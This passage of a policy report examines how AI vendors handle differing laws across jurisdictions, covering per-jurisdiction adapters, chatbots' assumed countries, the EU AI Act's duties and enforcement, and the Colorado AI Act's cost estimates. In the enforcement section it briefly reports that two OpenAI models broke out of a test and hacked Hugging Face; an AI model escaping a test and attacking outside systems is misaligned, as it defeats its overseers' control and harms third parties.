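The generated adapters did slightly better than separate fine-tuning and clearly better than prompting. Prompting also took 3.6 times as many tokens, because the model has to process the policies with every request. The cost of prompting therefore grows with use, whereas training the generator is a one-time expense. So if both methods met the legal requirements, a small vendor would tend to choose prompting and a large one the adapter.

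A vendor also has to be able to switch rules off, and the results on this were mixed. Pathmanathan and Huang counted how often the larger model's reasoning mentioned three of the policies. When they switched off the misinformation and privacy policies, mentions of misinformation fell from 266 to 61 and mentions of privacy fell from 172 to 81, while mentions of sexual content stayed about the same (97 and 100). But when they switched off the privacy and sexual content policies, mentions of misinformation rose from 266 to 359, although that policy had not changed. Prompting and separate fine-tuning had side effects of similar size.

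Switching a policy off did not always restore the original behaviour. After the first stage of training, the larger model still gave safe answers to 90.9% of the test prompts with the relevant policy off, compared with 80.0% for the unmodified model. Both models refused many requests about violence whatever the setting, because their original training had taught them to. So it is easier to add a restriction late than to remove one that training put in. If a vendor trains the strictest state's rule into the model, users everywhere are likely to get that rule.

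The tests used eight broad categories of harm, such as harassment, rather than actual laws. They included combinations of policies that were missing from the training data, but no entirely new policies. A vendor could therefore switch off a familiar rule if it were repealed, but might have to retrain the generator for a law that requires something new.

The 2ⁿ figure is also too high for a vendor that only has to follow local laws, because the vendor needs just one version for each set of rules in force. Fifty states with separate rules for adults and minors would require at most 100 versions, and fewer if several states had the same rules.

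### Separate post-training for each version

Of the four methods, separate post-training for each jurisdiction changes the model most deeply. If a law changes, the vendor has to collect new examples, retrain that jurisdiction's version and test it again. Replacing the underlying model means repeating this work for every version. Adapters must also be retrained when the model is replaced, because each one fits only the model it was trained on, whereas a policy written as text can move to the next model after testing. *PolicyAlign* (2026) aims to make post-training cheaper by working directly from a policy's text, since writing examples by hand for each new policy is expensive.

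In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the GDPR, the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU AI Act. They used about 5,000 cases and rewarded the model for correctly judging whether the law permitted the conduct, prohibited it or did not apply. Average accuracy rose from 79.7% to 88.3%. The largest gain was on the AI Act, from 70.5% to 84.3%. The HIPAA result is less certain because it rests on only about 43 test cases.

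This experiment shows that a small model can learn to apply particular laws, but the test measured how well it judged other people's conduct. A model that can spot an unlawful use of health data might still disclose such data itself. The small model also learned all three laws together, so the experiment doesn't show what it would cost to maintain a separate version for each.

### Which country's rules a chatbot assumes

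All of these methods require the system to know where the user is or which law applies. Models left to guess often rely on the language of the question. For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts on matters such as taxes and unemployment insurance without naming a country. They gave each prompt to four American and three Chinese models, in English and in Mandarin, under three system prompts. A bilingual annotator then labelled which country's institutions each of the 2,520 responses assumed.

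When one of the system prompts told the model to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English questions assumed American institutions, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese questions assumed Chinese ones. The direction was the same in all seven models. An English-speaking immigrant in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could therefore get an answer about the American system.

Without the instruction to be decisive, the models were more careful in English. The American models assumed US rules in 29.2% of their responses to English questions, and most of their other responses compared several countries or stayed general. A vendor that tells its chatbot to be decisive may therefore make this problem worse.

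Wang and Suresh can't say what causes the pattern, which could come from training data, human feedback or hidden instructions from the vendors. Their prompts were also shorter than most real questions. They recommend that a chatbot ask for the location or state which country its answer covers, and never infer the country from the language alone.

Most vendors can avoid the guessing by looking up the user's location and telling the model. The model then has to know the law that applies there. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests this for China, California and Germany with 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues, and each set of facts appears under all three legal systems. For example, if a 16-year-old buys an online membership, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China, the minor may be able to cancel it in California, and it may need the consent of the minor's legal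 representative in Germany.

The model answers three kinds of question. In the first, it gives the outcome in one named jurisdiction. In the second, it picks the correct set from several sets of three outcomes. In the third, it matches each jurisdiction to an outcome from a pool.

| Model | One jurisdiction named | Correct set of three | Each outcome matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
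| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.8% | 86.6% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

Most of the models could state the law of a place they were given, but many mixed up the places when they had to keep three apart. Some of the high scores result from how Yang and colleagues built the test. They sent a question to lawyers for review only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer, which removed many hard questions. The low scores in the last column are therefore puzzling, since earlier models from the same three companies had agreed on those answers. The format of the matching task may explain part of the drop.

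The models were worse at naming the law behind an answer. None scored above 67.9 out of 100 for how well its citations matched the correct ones, even when the question named a single jurisdiction. A vendor would therefore be unwise to rely on a model to recall its own legal duties.

A product should do better if ordinary software determines the jurisdiction first and gives the model only that jurisdiction's rules. This avoids the matching problem in CROSSLEX and keeps the system prompt short, which Peng and colleagues' results support. Vendors already use location to block individual features, as xAI has done with Grok's image editing.

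Location doesn't always settle which law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several places whose law might apply: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects live. If a user in Ohio uploads a photograph of someone in Illinois, the user's location may point to the wrong law. Legislators, courts, developers or users could decide which law applies.

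Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use live location data, account information and contracts that name the governing law to help choose which jurisdiction's rules to follow. A system could also query a regularly updated database of each jurisdiction's rules, or the vendor could write the rules for choosing a jurisdiction into the system prompt. They call for tests of how accurately AI systems choose.

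### Large models, and rules about training

The experiments that changed a model's weights mostly used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o, a much larger model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Its score rose from 0.264 to 0.361, but the share of answers with forbidden content also rose, from 0.8% to 13.3%. The service did not offer the second stage of their training, which had reduced such answers in the smaller model. A start-up that rents its model may face the same limit. None of these studies tested a commercial product with millions of users, some of whom would be trying to get around the rules.

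All the methods so far control what a model produces, so they can't satisfy a rule about how the vendor built it, such as the demand for representative datasets in the EU's 2021 draft. System prompts, filters and adapters leave the original training unchanged. A vendor that trained on unrepresentative data would have to train a second model on suitable data or train one model on such data for all its markets.

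## The EU AI Act and the makers of general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act includes rules about how vendors build their models, although most of the Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications, according to the European Commission's online guide, *AI Act*. The Commission's 2021 draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council of member states added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

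### What model makers have to do

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models all count. A company that makes such a model and offers it in the EU has to:

- keep technical documentation and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model makers
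- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, under which publishers can opt out of having their work used for training
- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model

Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", also have to test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

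A company can write most of the documentation after it has trained the model, but copyright opt-outs limit what data it can train on. The Act's preamble applies the copyright duty wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe from laxer copyright rules elsewhere. A vendor that trains in Texas and sells in France therefore has to respect European opt-outs. Unless it trains a second model, its Texan customers also get a model trained without the opted-out works.

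### Small firms and firms that modify a model

The chapter on models doesn't exempt small companies, but the compute threshold spares most of them the heavier duties, since few start-ups can afford a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A company that publishes its model's weights under a free and open licence can skip the documentation duties, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so it doesn't help the largest open models.

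The maximum fine is larger relative to revenue for small firms. The Commission can fine a model maker up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €5 billion in revenue, the maximum is €150 million. For one with €5 million, it is €15 million, three times its revenue. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so a start-up is unlikely to face the maximum, but its investors may still ask about it.

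Many small vendors fine-tune another company's model instead of training their own. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, such a vendor becomes a model maker only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, its duties cover only the modification. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 10²⁴. A fine-tuning run of 10²⁰ operations is 10,000 times smaller, so a small vendor could train a separate adapter for each European country without taking on these duties.

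A start-up that turns a supplier's general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants takes on the obligations of a high-risk system's provider, because it has changed what the product is for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists what the supplier must then give the start-up: technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But the supplier does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of service, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The start-up would then have to do all the compliance work itself.

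### What applies in December 2026

The July amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the dates for model makers. Parliament approved the EU simplification package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

| Date | What applies from then | Effect of the omnibus |
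|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices | None |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of general-purpose models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most transparency rules | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New rule |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale in August | Four months later |
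| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 16 months later |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 12 months later |

Makers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The postponement is largely due to missing technical standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows such a standard. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires, such as what counts as adequate accuracy, which raises the fixed compliance cost.

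The omnibus also made the high-risk rules lighter for smaller companies. They can use a simplified documentation form, and all small and medium-sized firms can now use a simplified quality system, which only the very smallest could do before. Some concessions now extend to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. According to the preamble, these companies have just outgrown the help for small firms and face rules written for large ones. That fits Trebbi and Zhang's finding that American firms with around 500 employees spend the largest share of their wage bill on compliance.

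The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the omnibus only provided more time. The extra time helps a start-up somewhat, but the company still has to decide now whether to build a product that will need the paperwork in a year.

### Enforcement so far

Enforcement of the EU's rules on AI models began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

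The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

A serious incident had already tested the system. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

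*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also covers an open letter urging the EU to move from requests for information to evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal from the market. According to the letter, the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. If companies conclude that fines won't follow, some may relax their compliance, as many websites did in the months after the GDPR deadline.

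### Who signed the code of practice

The Act's model chapter is short, so the Commission had independent experts write a longer code of practice, which it published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter supplies a form for documenting a model, and its copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions to crawlers. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories that make such models agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and report to the AI Office on each model.

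About 26 companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI at the start, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

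An earlier copy of the European Commission's list had 28 names. Eight no longer appear, most of them little-known firms such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one new name has been added. The Act did not necessarily drive these eight out of the market, since they may never have made general-purpose models and a company can leave the list and stay in business.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI praised the safety part but called the copyright provisions overreach. xAI's position fits the forking theory quite well. A safety framework is mostly testing and paperwork, which a company can do once for a model it sells everywhere, whereas the copyright rules affect the training data. However, two companies are too few to test the theory, and both had other reasons to dislike copyright rules.

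Companies that refuse to sign the code of practice keep all their duties under the Act. They have to demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signing should bring lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Signing doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would, and as of October the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. The code is probably most useful to a small model maker without a legal department, because the company can fill in a form instead of making a legal argument.

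### Do signatories apply their safety frameworks worldwide?

The code binds a signatory only for models it offers in the EU. In practice, a company tests a model before releasing it anywhere, and the tests cover the same model that Americans or Indians will use. Limiting a safety framework to Europe would only make sense for a vendor with a separate European model. A company can, however, send its reports to the AI Office and to nobody else.

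Even where a framework applies worldwide, the code may not be the reason. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published their first safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024, more than a year before the code existed. They may have expected regulation, but Frankenreiter would class most of this as voluntary compliance. Vendors that had no framework until they signed would be better evidence for a Brussels effect. Laws in several American states now require similar documents, which makes the EU's influence harder to isolate with each new release.

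### The 2022 forecasts

Siegmann and Anderljung worked from the 2021 draft, so most of their forecasts concern high-risk systems, an estimated 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. They thought companies were most likely to comply worldwide with the requirements on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They expected more of an effect on medical devices, some worker-management software and some legal technology than on credit scoring and government systems, whose markets tend to be regional.

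Nobody can check these forecasts yet, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Model makers' behaviour is the closest available test, and on documentation and risk management it matches the predicted direction. But this is an easy test, because a company can use the same document to describe a model in every country.

They saw only a small chance that the Act's bans would change products outside Europe. The new ban on sexual images may be a better test of this than the older bans. It covers systems that can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble suggests safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, filters and limits on use. The law leaves the choice to the vendor, which could apply a filter only to Europeans. The ban took effect on 2 December, so it is too early to see a pattern.

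They gave labels on AI-generated content a modest chance of being used worldwide, because removing them outside the EU might look dishonest. OpenAI began adding hidden provenance data to its images in February 2024, two and a half years before the EU required it, and did not limit this to Europeans. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have since signed a separate EU code on labelling, according to 高. The forecast looks good, though companies may be adding labels because they themselves worry about fakes.

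On foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models, they suggested that developers might want products built on their models to meet EU requirements by default. How far this goes should depend on how early in development a vendor would have to fork, or make a separate version for the EU. Model makers do seem to avoid early forks. They generally offer Europeans the same model as everyone else and vary the things around it. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the UK and American terms of service for Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, and found that the UK terms give consumers far more protection. The UK is outside the EU, but a contract is about the cheapest thing a vendor can vary by country.

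### Models and features withheld from the EU

Vendors have also held products back. In most of the well-known cases, the company or a regulator cited a law other than the AI Act, although people often blame the Act.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after the US and UK | Privacy: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
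| Meta AI assistant | On hold from June 2024, arrived in March 2025 | Privacy: a dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the US | Competition: the Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models and Llama 4 | Licence excludes individuals and companies based in the EU | Privacy, by Meta's account in 2024 |
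| Tencent's HunyuanVideo | Licence excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea | Not stated |
| Meta's Muse agent | Arrived on 7 December 2026, after the US and Canada | Not established |

In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) in the EU, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It told the news site Axios that the problem was training on European users' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. The first five cases in the table all began before August 2025, when the duties on model makers took effect, so the Act could have contributed to them only through companies' expectations of it. That is possible for the Llama 4 licence of April 2025. Tencent's exclusion is hard to interpret because the Act does not apply in two of the three places it names.

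Muse is the only case from after the Act's duties began. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European launch, and *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) notes that Muse launched first in the US and Canada. Companies also stagger launches for reasons such as translation and server capacity, so this order is weak evidence of a legal cause.

The Llama licences bar companies based in the EU from using the models, but let Europeans use products that contain them. A start-up in Berlin therefore can't legally build an app on Llama 4 that a start-up in San Francisco could build and sell in Berlin. Whichever law caused the exclusion, it deprived European developers of free models that their foreign competitors can still use.

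Meta may stop supplying open-weight models to anyone. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of its newest model, Muse Wonder.

### The Act's effect on start-ups

The duties likely to be most expensive for most small European vendors don't apply yet, so nobody can have measured how complying with them affects start-ups. The best-known figure is an EU-funded forecast that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of a high-risk system. The duties on makers of general-purpose models have applied for 16 months and been enforceable for four.

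Investors may still have pulled back in anticipation of the Act. A researcher could look for this by comparing investment in European start-ups in high-risk fields, such as hiring software, with investment in other European start-ups, before and after the 2021 draft. Comparing Europe with the United States would be much less informative, because generative AI boomed in the same years and most of the money went to a few American companies that would probably have attracted it whatever the EU did.

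### One regulator for some vendors, 27 for others

The AI Act is a single text for 27 countries, and only the Commission enforces the duties of model makers, so N in the cost formula stays at 1 for them. But high-risk systems mostly come under national authorities, which have been slow to form. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission who their contact point was.

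The omnibus sharpened this division. It gives the AI Office sole supervision, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Google would deal mainly with Brussels over a product built on Gemini, while a start-up selling a similar product built on Gemini would answer to national authorities, possibly in several countries. If those authorities interpret the Act differently, the extra cost falls on vendors that rent their models, as most small vendors do. The Act requires the authorities to coordinate, so this extra cost is still only a risk.

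The same concern applies to regulatory sandboxes, which let a company test a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Every member state must have at least one running by August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. They are the EU's main practical help for small vendors, who get priority access.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reviewed the 27 countries' preparations as of June 2025 and warned that their differing approaches could lead to inconsistent interpretations of the Act. Companies might then shop around for the most convenient sandbox. A start-up could also leave one country's sandbox with advice that another country's authority disagrees with.

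Ahern also doubts that companies will want to take part. A sandbox can't relax the Act's rules, and finishing one doesn't give a company the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Companies may also worry about showing a regulator their trade secrets. However, the Act protects participants from fines if they follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, which matters more to a start-up than to Google.

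To prevent this divergence, the omnibus requires the Commission to set common rules for sandboxes, including how regulators govern them, and lets countries run them jointly. The AI Office may open its own sandbox, but only for the systems it supervises. A start-up that rents its model from another company would normally have to use a national sandbox.

Evidence on whether sandboxes work comes mostly from finance, where 19 EU countries have run them. Ahern cites studies that link their introduction to more venture investment in financial technology, but countries that open sandboxes may also be friendlier to start-ups in other ways. Policymakers gave the World Bank mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition. A sandbox takes a lot of a regulator's time and directly helps only the companies admitted to it.

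## The Colorado AI Act and the estimates of what compliance costs

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, with duties similar to those in the EU AI Act. The legislature replaced it two years later, before any company had to comply, so nobody could measure its effect on vendors. By then its opponents had published precise estimates of how many jobs it would destroy. People who argue that divergent AI laws ruin small companies often cite those estimates, or similar ones from Europe.

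### What the 2024 law required of vendors

The law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that make or substantially influence "consequential decisions" about matters such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Software that screens job applications counted as high-risk, and software that recommends films did not. The aim was to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of traits such as race or age. Developers, who build or substantially modify a system, had to:

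- describe its foreseeable uses and its known harmful ones
- document the types of training data, the system's limits and how they had tested it for discrimination
- give customers the information they needed to assess the system's impact
- report credible evidence of discrimination to the state's attorney general

Deployers, the businesses that use such a system, had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year. They also had to tell people when they used AI in a decision, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal to a human. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's fiscal analysis (2024). Individuals could not sue, according to a brief by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

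Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the yearly assessments if they did not train the system on their own data. This exemption helped the customers of AI vendors more than the vendors, because a ten-person start-up that sold hiring software counted as a developer and had the same documentation duties as a company with 10,000 employees.

### From signature to repeal

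Governor Jared Polis signed the law reluctantly, warning of a "complex compliance regime", and urged Congress to override such state laws. A bill to narrow and delay the Colorado law and exempt small businesses failed in committee in 2025, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork*. The legislature then postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

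Elon Musk's xAI challenged the law's constitutionality in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. The court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). A bipartisan legislative committee had meanwhile recommended a narrower law (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Polis signed it on May 14 as SB 26-189.

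The new law, SB 189, applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision. It keeps some documentation duties and requires businesses to notify people, who can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. It drops the earlier act's risk programmes, impact assessments and general duty of care. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

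SB 189 voids contract clauses that make one party cover the cost of another's discriminatory use of the technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A bank therefore can't use its bargaining power to make a start-up pay for the bank's discriminatory use of its AI. This provision may matter more to small vendors than the shorter list of duties.

Colorado published its latest draft rules on October 6, less than three months before the law takes effect. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The state had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw also complained, fairly, that Colorado had published no quantitative estimate of what compliance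 with the replacement law would cost.

Vendors that prepared early for the 2024 law paid for some work they no longer need, and those that waited avoided that expense. A start-up may be more likely to wait because it has no legal department to begin the work, but it then has less time to catch up if a law takes effect on schedule.

### The case that such laws ruin small vendors

The lobby group Engine, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the US Chamber of Commerce have each made a version of this argument. Engine blames inconsistency between state laws more than any single rule, since a start-up with users in a dozen states may face a dozen sets of duties. It also argues that the retreat from broad laws like Colorado's has not ended the problem. In 2026 Colorado, Alabama and Washington adopted or advanced separate rules on AI in health insurance decisions, so a start-up that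 sells claims software has several new sets of rules to track.

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that audits and impact assessments most burden companies without a general counsel. They cite the GDPR, which they say affected small firms' profits more than large firms'. They wrote the post for Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups.

Perault and Ramaswamy also make a legal argument that small AI companies can't escape state laws. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, partly because farmers could meet California's standard on all their farms, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers often lack such options. A developer can't keep an open model, which anyone can download, out of one state. It can't limit a safety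 assessment to one state, because the document describes the whole model. And it can't easily pass on the cost if the product is free.

The point about open models is strong, because companies that run their own services can leave a state more easily than open-model developers can, as Google and Sony did when they withheld features or products from Illinois. A vendor can reuse most of an assessment of the whole model in every state, which partly undermines the claim that a patchwork of state laws multiplies costs.

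### Forty thousand jobs in Colorado

The most quoted estimate of the Colorado law's cost comes from the Common Sense Institute (CSI), a Colorado research group that advocates free enterprise. In *Unintended Costs*, Young, McKennie and Hereford (2025) forecast a loss of about 40,000 jobs and nearly $7 billion in economic output in 2030. They assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services, and put that assumption into REMI, a commercial simulation of regional economies. They did not survey companies or price the work the law required.

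The 1% figure was chosen partly because data were scarce and partly to demonstrate that "even a minimal cost burden" would do serious damage. The result is therefore REMI's prediction for a 1% rise in those industries' costs from any cause, and is not evidence that this law would raise them by that much.

The same report contains several other scenarios, and the results vary enormously.

| What CSI assumed | Jobs missing in 2030 | GDP missing in 2030 |
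|---|---|---|
| Venture investment grows 17% less | 328 | $61 million |
| Venture investment grows 39.6% less | 764 | $143 million |
| All industries spend 10% more on human-resources technology | 1,480 | $171 million |
| Technology sector adds about 40% less to growth | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Production costs rise 1% in six industries | about 40,000 | over $4 billion |

The human-resources scenario allows a rough check on the headline figure of 40,000 fewer jobs, because it starts from an amount of money. In that scenario, an extra cost of about $99 million leads to 1,480 fewer jobs. At the same ratio, 40,000 fewer jobs would require compliance costs of about $2.7 billion a year. The ratio differs between industries, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but CSI does not list tasks that would together cost close to that much.

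The first, second and fourth rows concern AI developers and the technology sector. Young and colleagues took the percentages from research on venture capital in Europe after the GDPR, and called the 764-job result the "more likely scenario" of the two based on venture investment. They then applied the larger percentage, which measured the drop in money raised per deal, to the whole technology sector's contribution to Colorado's growth, which made the estimated job loss 40 times larger. A fall in the size of venture deals is weak evidence of how the law would affect established employers such as telecoms and aerospace firms, which don't depend on venture capital.

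In June 2026, a month after the repeal, an opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), repeated the larger estimate of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion. It also cited a Colorado Chamber Foundation report claiming that the law had helped to cause a "tech-exodus". Companies may well have changed their plans because they expected the law to apply, but technology companies also move and cut jobs for many other reasons. To show that the law had an effect, a researcher would have to compare Colorado with similar states over the same two years.

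Young and colleagues mention that a company might need a separate version of its product for Colorado or have to leave the state, but their scenarios model only the cost of Colorado's law, not the added cost of laws that differ between states. They also say they mostly left out effects on consumers, so the estimates include no benefit from preventing discrimination.

### From one state to the whole country

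Crenshaw and Richards (2025) extended the Colorado figures to the whole country for the US Chamber of Commerce. In one scenario, applying Colorado's rules nationwide slows small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%, which could eliminate 92,000 jobs. In another, a 1% fall in productivity leads to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030.

They use the 1% fall as a forecast for the United States and attribute it to CSI as a projection of the law's effect. But the James Madison Institute had assumed the figure in a study of Florida, and CSI calculated what the same assumption would mean for Colorado. CSI also explained that the 1% represented forgone productivity growth, not a decline.

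Both scenarios assume the same rules in every state. They therefore estimate the cost of a strict law, and the estimate would be the same if Congress enacted Colorado's law. Crenshaw and Richards nevertheless use them to argue for one federal standard over a patchwork of state laws. A federal standard would save money only if it were more lenient than the state laws or if the differences between those laws were expensive.

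They also report that 65% of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI rules, and that a third would scale back their use of AI under rules like Colorado's and California's. If they did cut back, their AI suppliers would lose sales, and small suppliers might lose more, but the survey asked about intentions and didn't track what businesses later did.

By another estimate, new rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions would cost a small business in California nearly $16,000 a year. Crenshaw and Richards suggest that small businesses elsewhere would have to absorb such costs to sell nationally, and use a coffee shop owner as an example. But few coffee shops would meet the revenue or data thresholds in California's privacy law.

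### Two European percentages

The estimate that the EU's AI Act could add up to 17% to a system's cost has a better foundation because it adds up the costs of individual tasks. The think tank CEPS and partner consultancies produced it for the European Commission in 2021, based on the work needed to meet the draft act's requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The total was about €29,000 for a system that cost €170,000 to develop.

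The 17% estimate applies only to high-risk systems and assumes that the company previously did none of this work. A vendor that already did half of it would face an increase of about 8.5%. Several of the study's researchers published a clarification later in 2021 because people were quoting 17% as the cost for AI in general. People still tend to leave out these conditions. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, which argues for automating compliance, put the cost at up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system. They add that selling in several jurisdictions would increase the percentage, but don't estimate by how much.

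In its own impact assessment, the Commission estimated a lower range of 6 to 10% of investment in high-risk AI. Meeting the requirements would cost 4 to 5%, and having compliance verified would cost another 2 to 5%. The Commission called this estimate a theoretical maximum. Companies that already tested and documented their systems would pay less.

A percentage is misleading for small vendors because it suggests that the cost shrinks with the product. The CEPS study separately priced a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that a high-risk provider must have. Setting one up from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it would cost about €71,000 a year. Setup alone would cost more than developing the study's typical system. A company with 20 high-risk products could spread the maintenance cost at roughly €3,600 a year per product, while a start-up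 with one product would bear all of it.

Marino and Lane also cite an estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems. The top of the set-up range plus a year of maintenance is almost exactly that amount, so the estimate probably applies to a company that starts with no quality system. The simplified quality system that smaller firms can now use should reduce this cost, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

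Like CSI, the European researchers estimated the cost of a single set of rules. Their figures don't cover what happens when a second jurisdiction has slightly different requirements.

### Fifteen organisations in Canada

Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, does try to price the differences. Canada has no general AI law, so organisations may face a federal directive, privacy laws and separate provincial rules. Etemad reports data from 15 organisations: five federal, five provincial and five private companies operating in several provinces. Those that assessed each system separately for each jurisdiction spent:

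- 12 to 16 weeks per system, or 192 to 256 hours of work
- $45,000 to $75,000 per system on outside experts, where they lacked their own
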